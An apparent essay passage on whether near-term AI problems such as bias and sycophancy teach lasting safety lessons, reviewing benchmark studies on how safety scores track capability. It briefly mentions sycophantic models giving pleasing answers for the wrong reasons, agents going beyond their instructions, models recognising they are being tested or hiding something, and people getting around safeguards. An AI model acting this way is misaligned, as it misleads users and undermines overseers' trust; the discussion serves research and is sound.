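A near-term lesson has little lasting value if later systems wouldn't have had the problem anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for problems of this kind by testing whether more capable models also score better on safety tests. They combined the results of 12 ordinary tests, in subjects such as mathematics and reading, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test, counting anything below 40 percent as low. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

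| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| Avoiding stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions | −37% |
| Resisting tricks people use to get forbidden answers | −31% |
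| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half the tests mostly tracked general capability, which makes it easy to present capability gains as safety progress, a practice called safetywashing. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to focus on faults that will remain or appear in later models, and less on those that will probably disappear as models improve.

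The results count against the assumption that alignment is the lasting problem and bias is a temporary defect. Scores on the standard alignment tests correlated with capability, while scores on most bias tests did not. The exceptions included a bias test whose questions contained enough information to work out the right answer. That test mostly measured reading comprehension, and its scores had a 77 percent correlation with capability.

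But the standard alignment tests measured only whether people liked a model's answers. They barely tested for the problem that worries Christiano, a model that gives pleasing answers for the wrong reasons, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that such tests don't capture the dangerous cases. The method also can't show what causes the correlations. Companies with the most capable models often do the most safety training, so a high correlation may partly reflect deliberate work that the companies could have neglected.

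Newer studies give mixed evidence on whether more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found little connection between models' general capability and their tendency to take dangerous actions. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable agents were generally safer when planning long computer tasks, though still far from reliable. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on how they apply human rights to people's actual circumstances. No model scored above 3.08 for avoiding harm, although the best reached 4.41 for understanding and 4.76 for tone. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on avoiding harm.

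Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared safety tests for AI agents on models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the tests ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the best at not carrying out harmful tasks, but when it judged records of other agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4 percent of the harmless ones as harmless. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five models on that judging test's main score. The choice of score also mattered, because more capable models did much better at judging overall but hardly any better at recognising harmless behaviour.

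Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. With seven models, they saw an apparently clear trade-off between two kinds of safety, a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Claims that capability does or doesn't bring safety often rest on a few models, so people should be slow to drop a problem just because one test suggests it will disappear. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that capability and safety only partly improve together, and that safety-specific training reduces failures more than would be expected from capability alone.

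### Which problems carry over

Researchers are most likely to learn something useful about later systems from a near-term problem if the same process will cause trouble in those systems, greater capability won't remove it, and the solution still works when nobody knows the right answer or the system is hiding something. Sycophancy fits these conditions well. It comes from rewarding answers that people like, as in the GPT-4o update, and better models may become better at pleasing people. Agents that go beyond their instructions, as in the Medicare breach, and resistance to misuse are also good choices. People who want sexual images of a classmate and people who want help with a biological weapon both look for ways around a model's safeguards, and researchers can study the first group without waiting for the second.

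Interpretability may carry over too. Karvonen and Marks used an interpretability method to remove bias, and finding where a model represents race may be good practice for finding where it represents that it is being tested. Accountability law is harder to judge, because Critch and Christiano could each point to cases that support their view.

Fixes to face analysis and hospital scores carry over poorly to later systems because they depend on the right photographs or the right measure of illness. Researchers had also known for decades that a bad proxy produces bad results. Most factual errors are also a poor choice of problem for safety researchers to work on, since more capable models make fewer of them.

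Some of the projects with the strongest case for helping people now are therefore among the least useful as preparation for later systems. This is a problem only for someone who wants one project to serve both purposes. If a project matters because of what it teaches about later systems, that part of its importance is instrumental, and it has to compete with research that studies the later danger directly.

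In the invented comparison between biased triage and extinction, the lessons from triage work don't change what the newcomer should do, even if a year of that work achieves a tenth as much against extinction as a year of direct work. On the optimistic figures, her year on triage adds 40 life-years by improving triage and 2,900 through the lessons, but a year of direct work on extinction would add 29,000. On the pessimistic figures, the lessons add less than one life-year, and she should choose triage anyway for the sake of the patients. The lessons would change her choice if the two options were already close, or if the near-term problem were the best available place to study the later one, which may well be true of sycophancy.

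When a researcher can stop also depends on which of the two reasons she has. If she studies sycophancy only for its lessons, she can move on once she understands how training causes it or somebody else publishes the answer. If she studies it to help the people who use the chatbot, she has work to do until the company fixes it.
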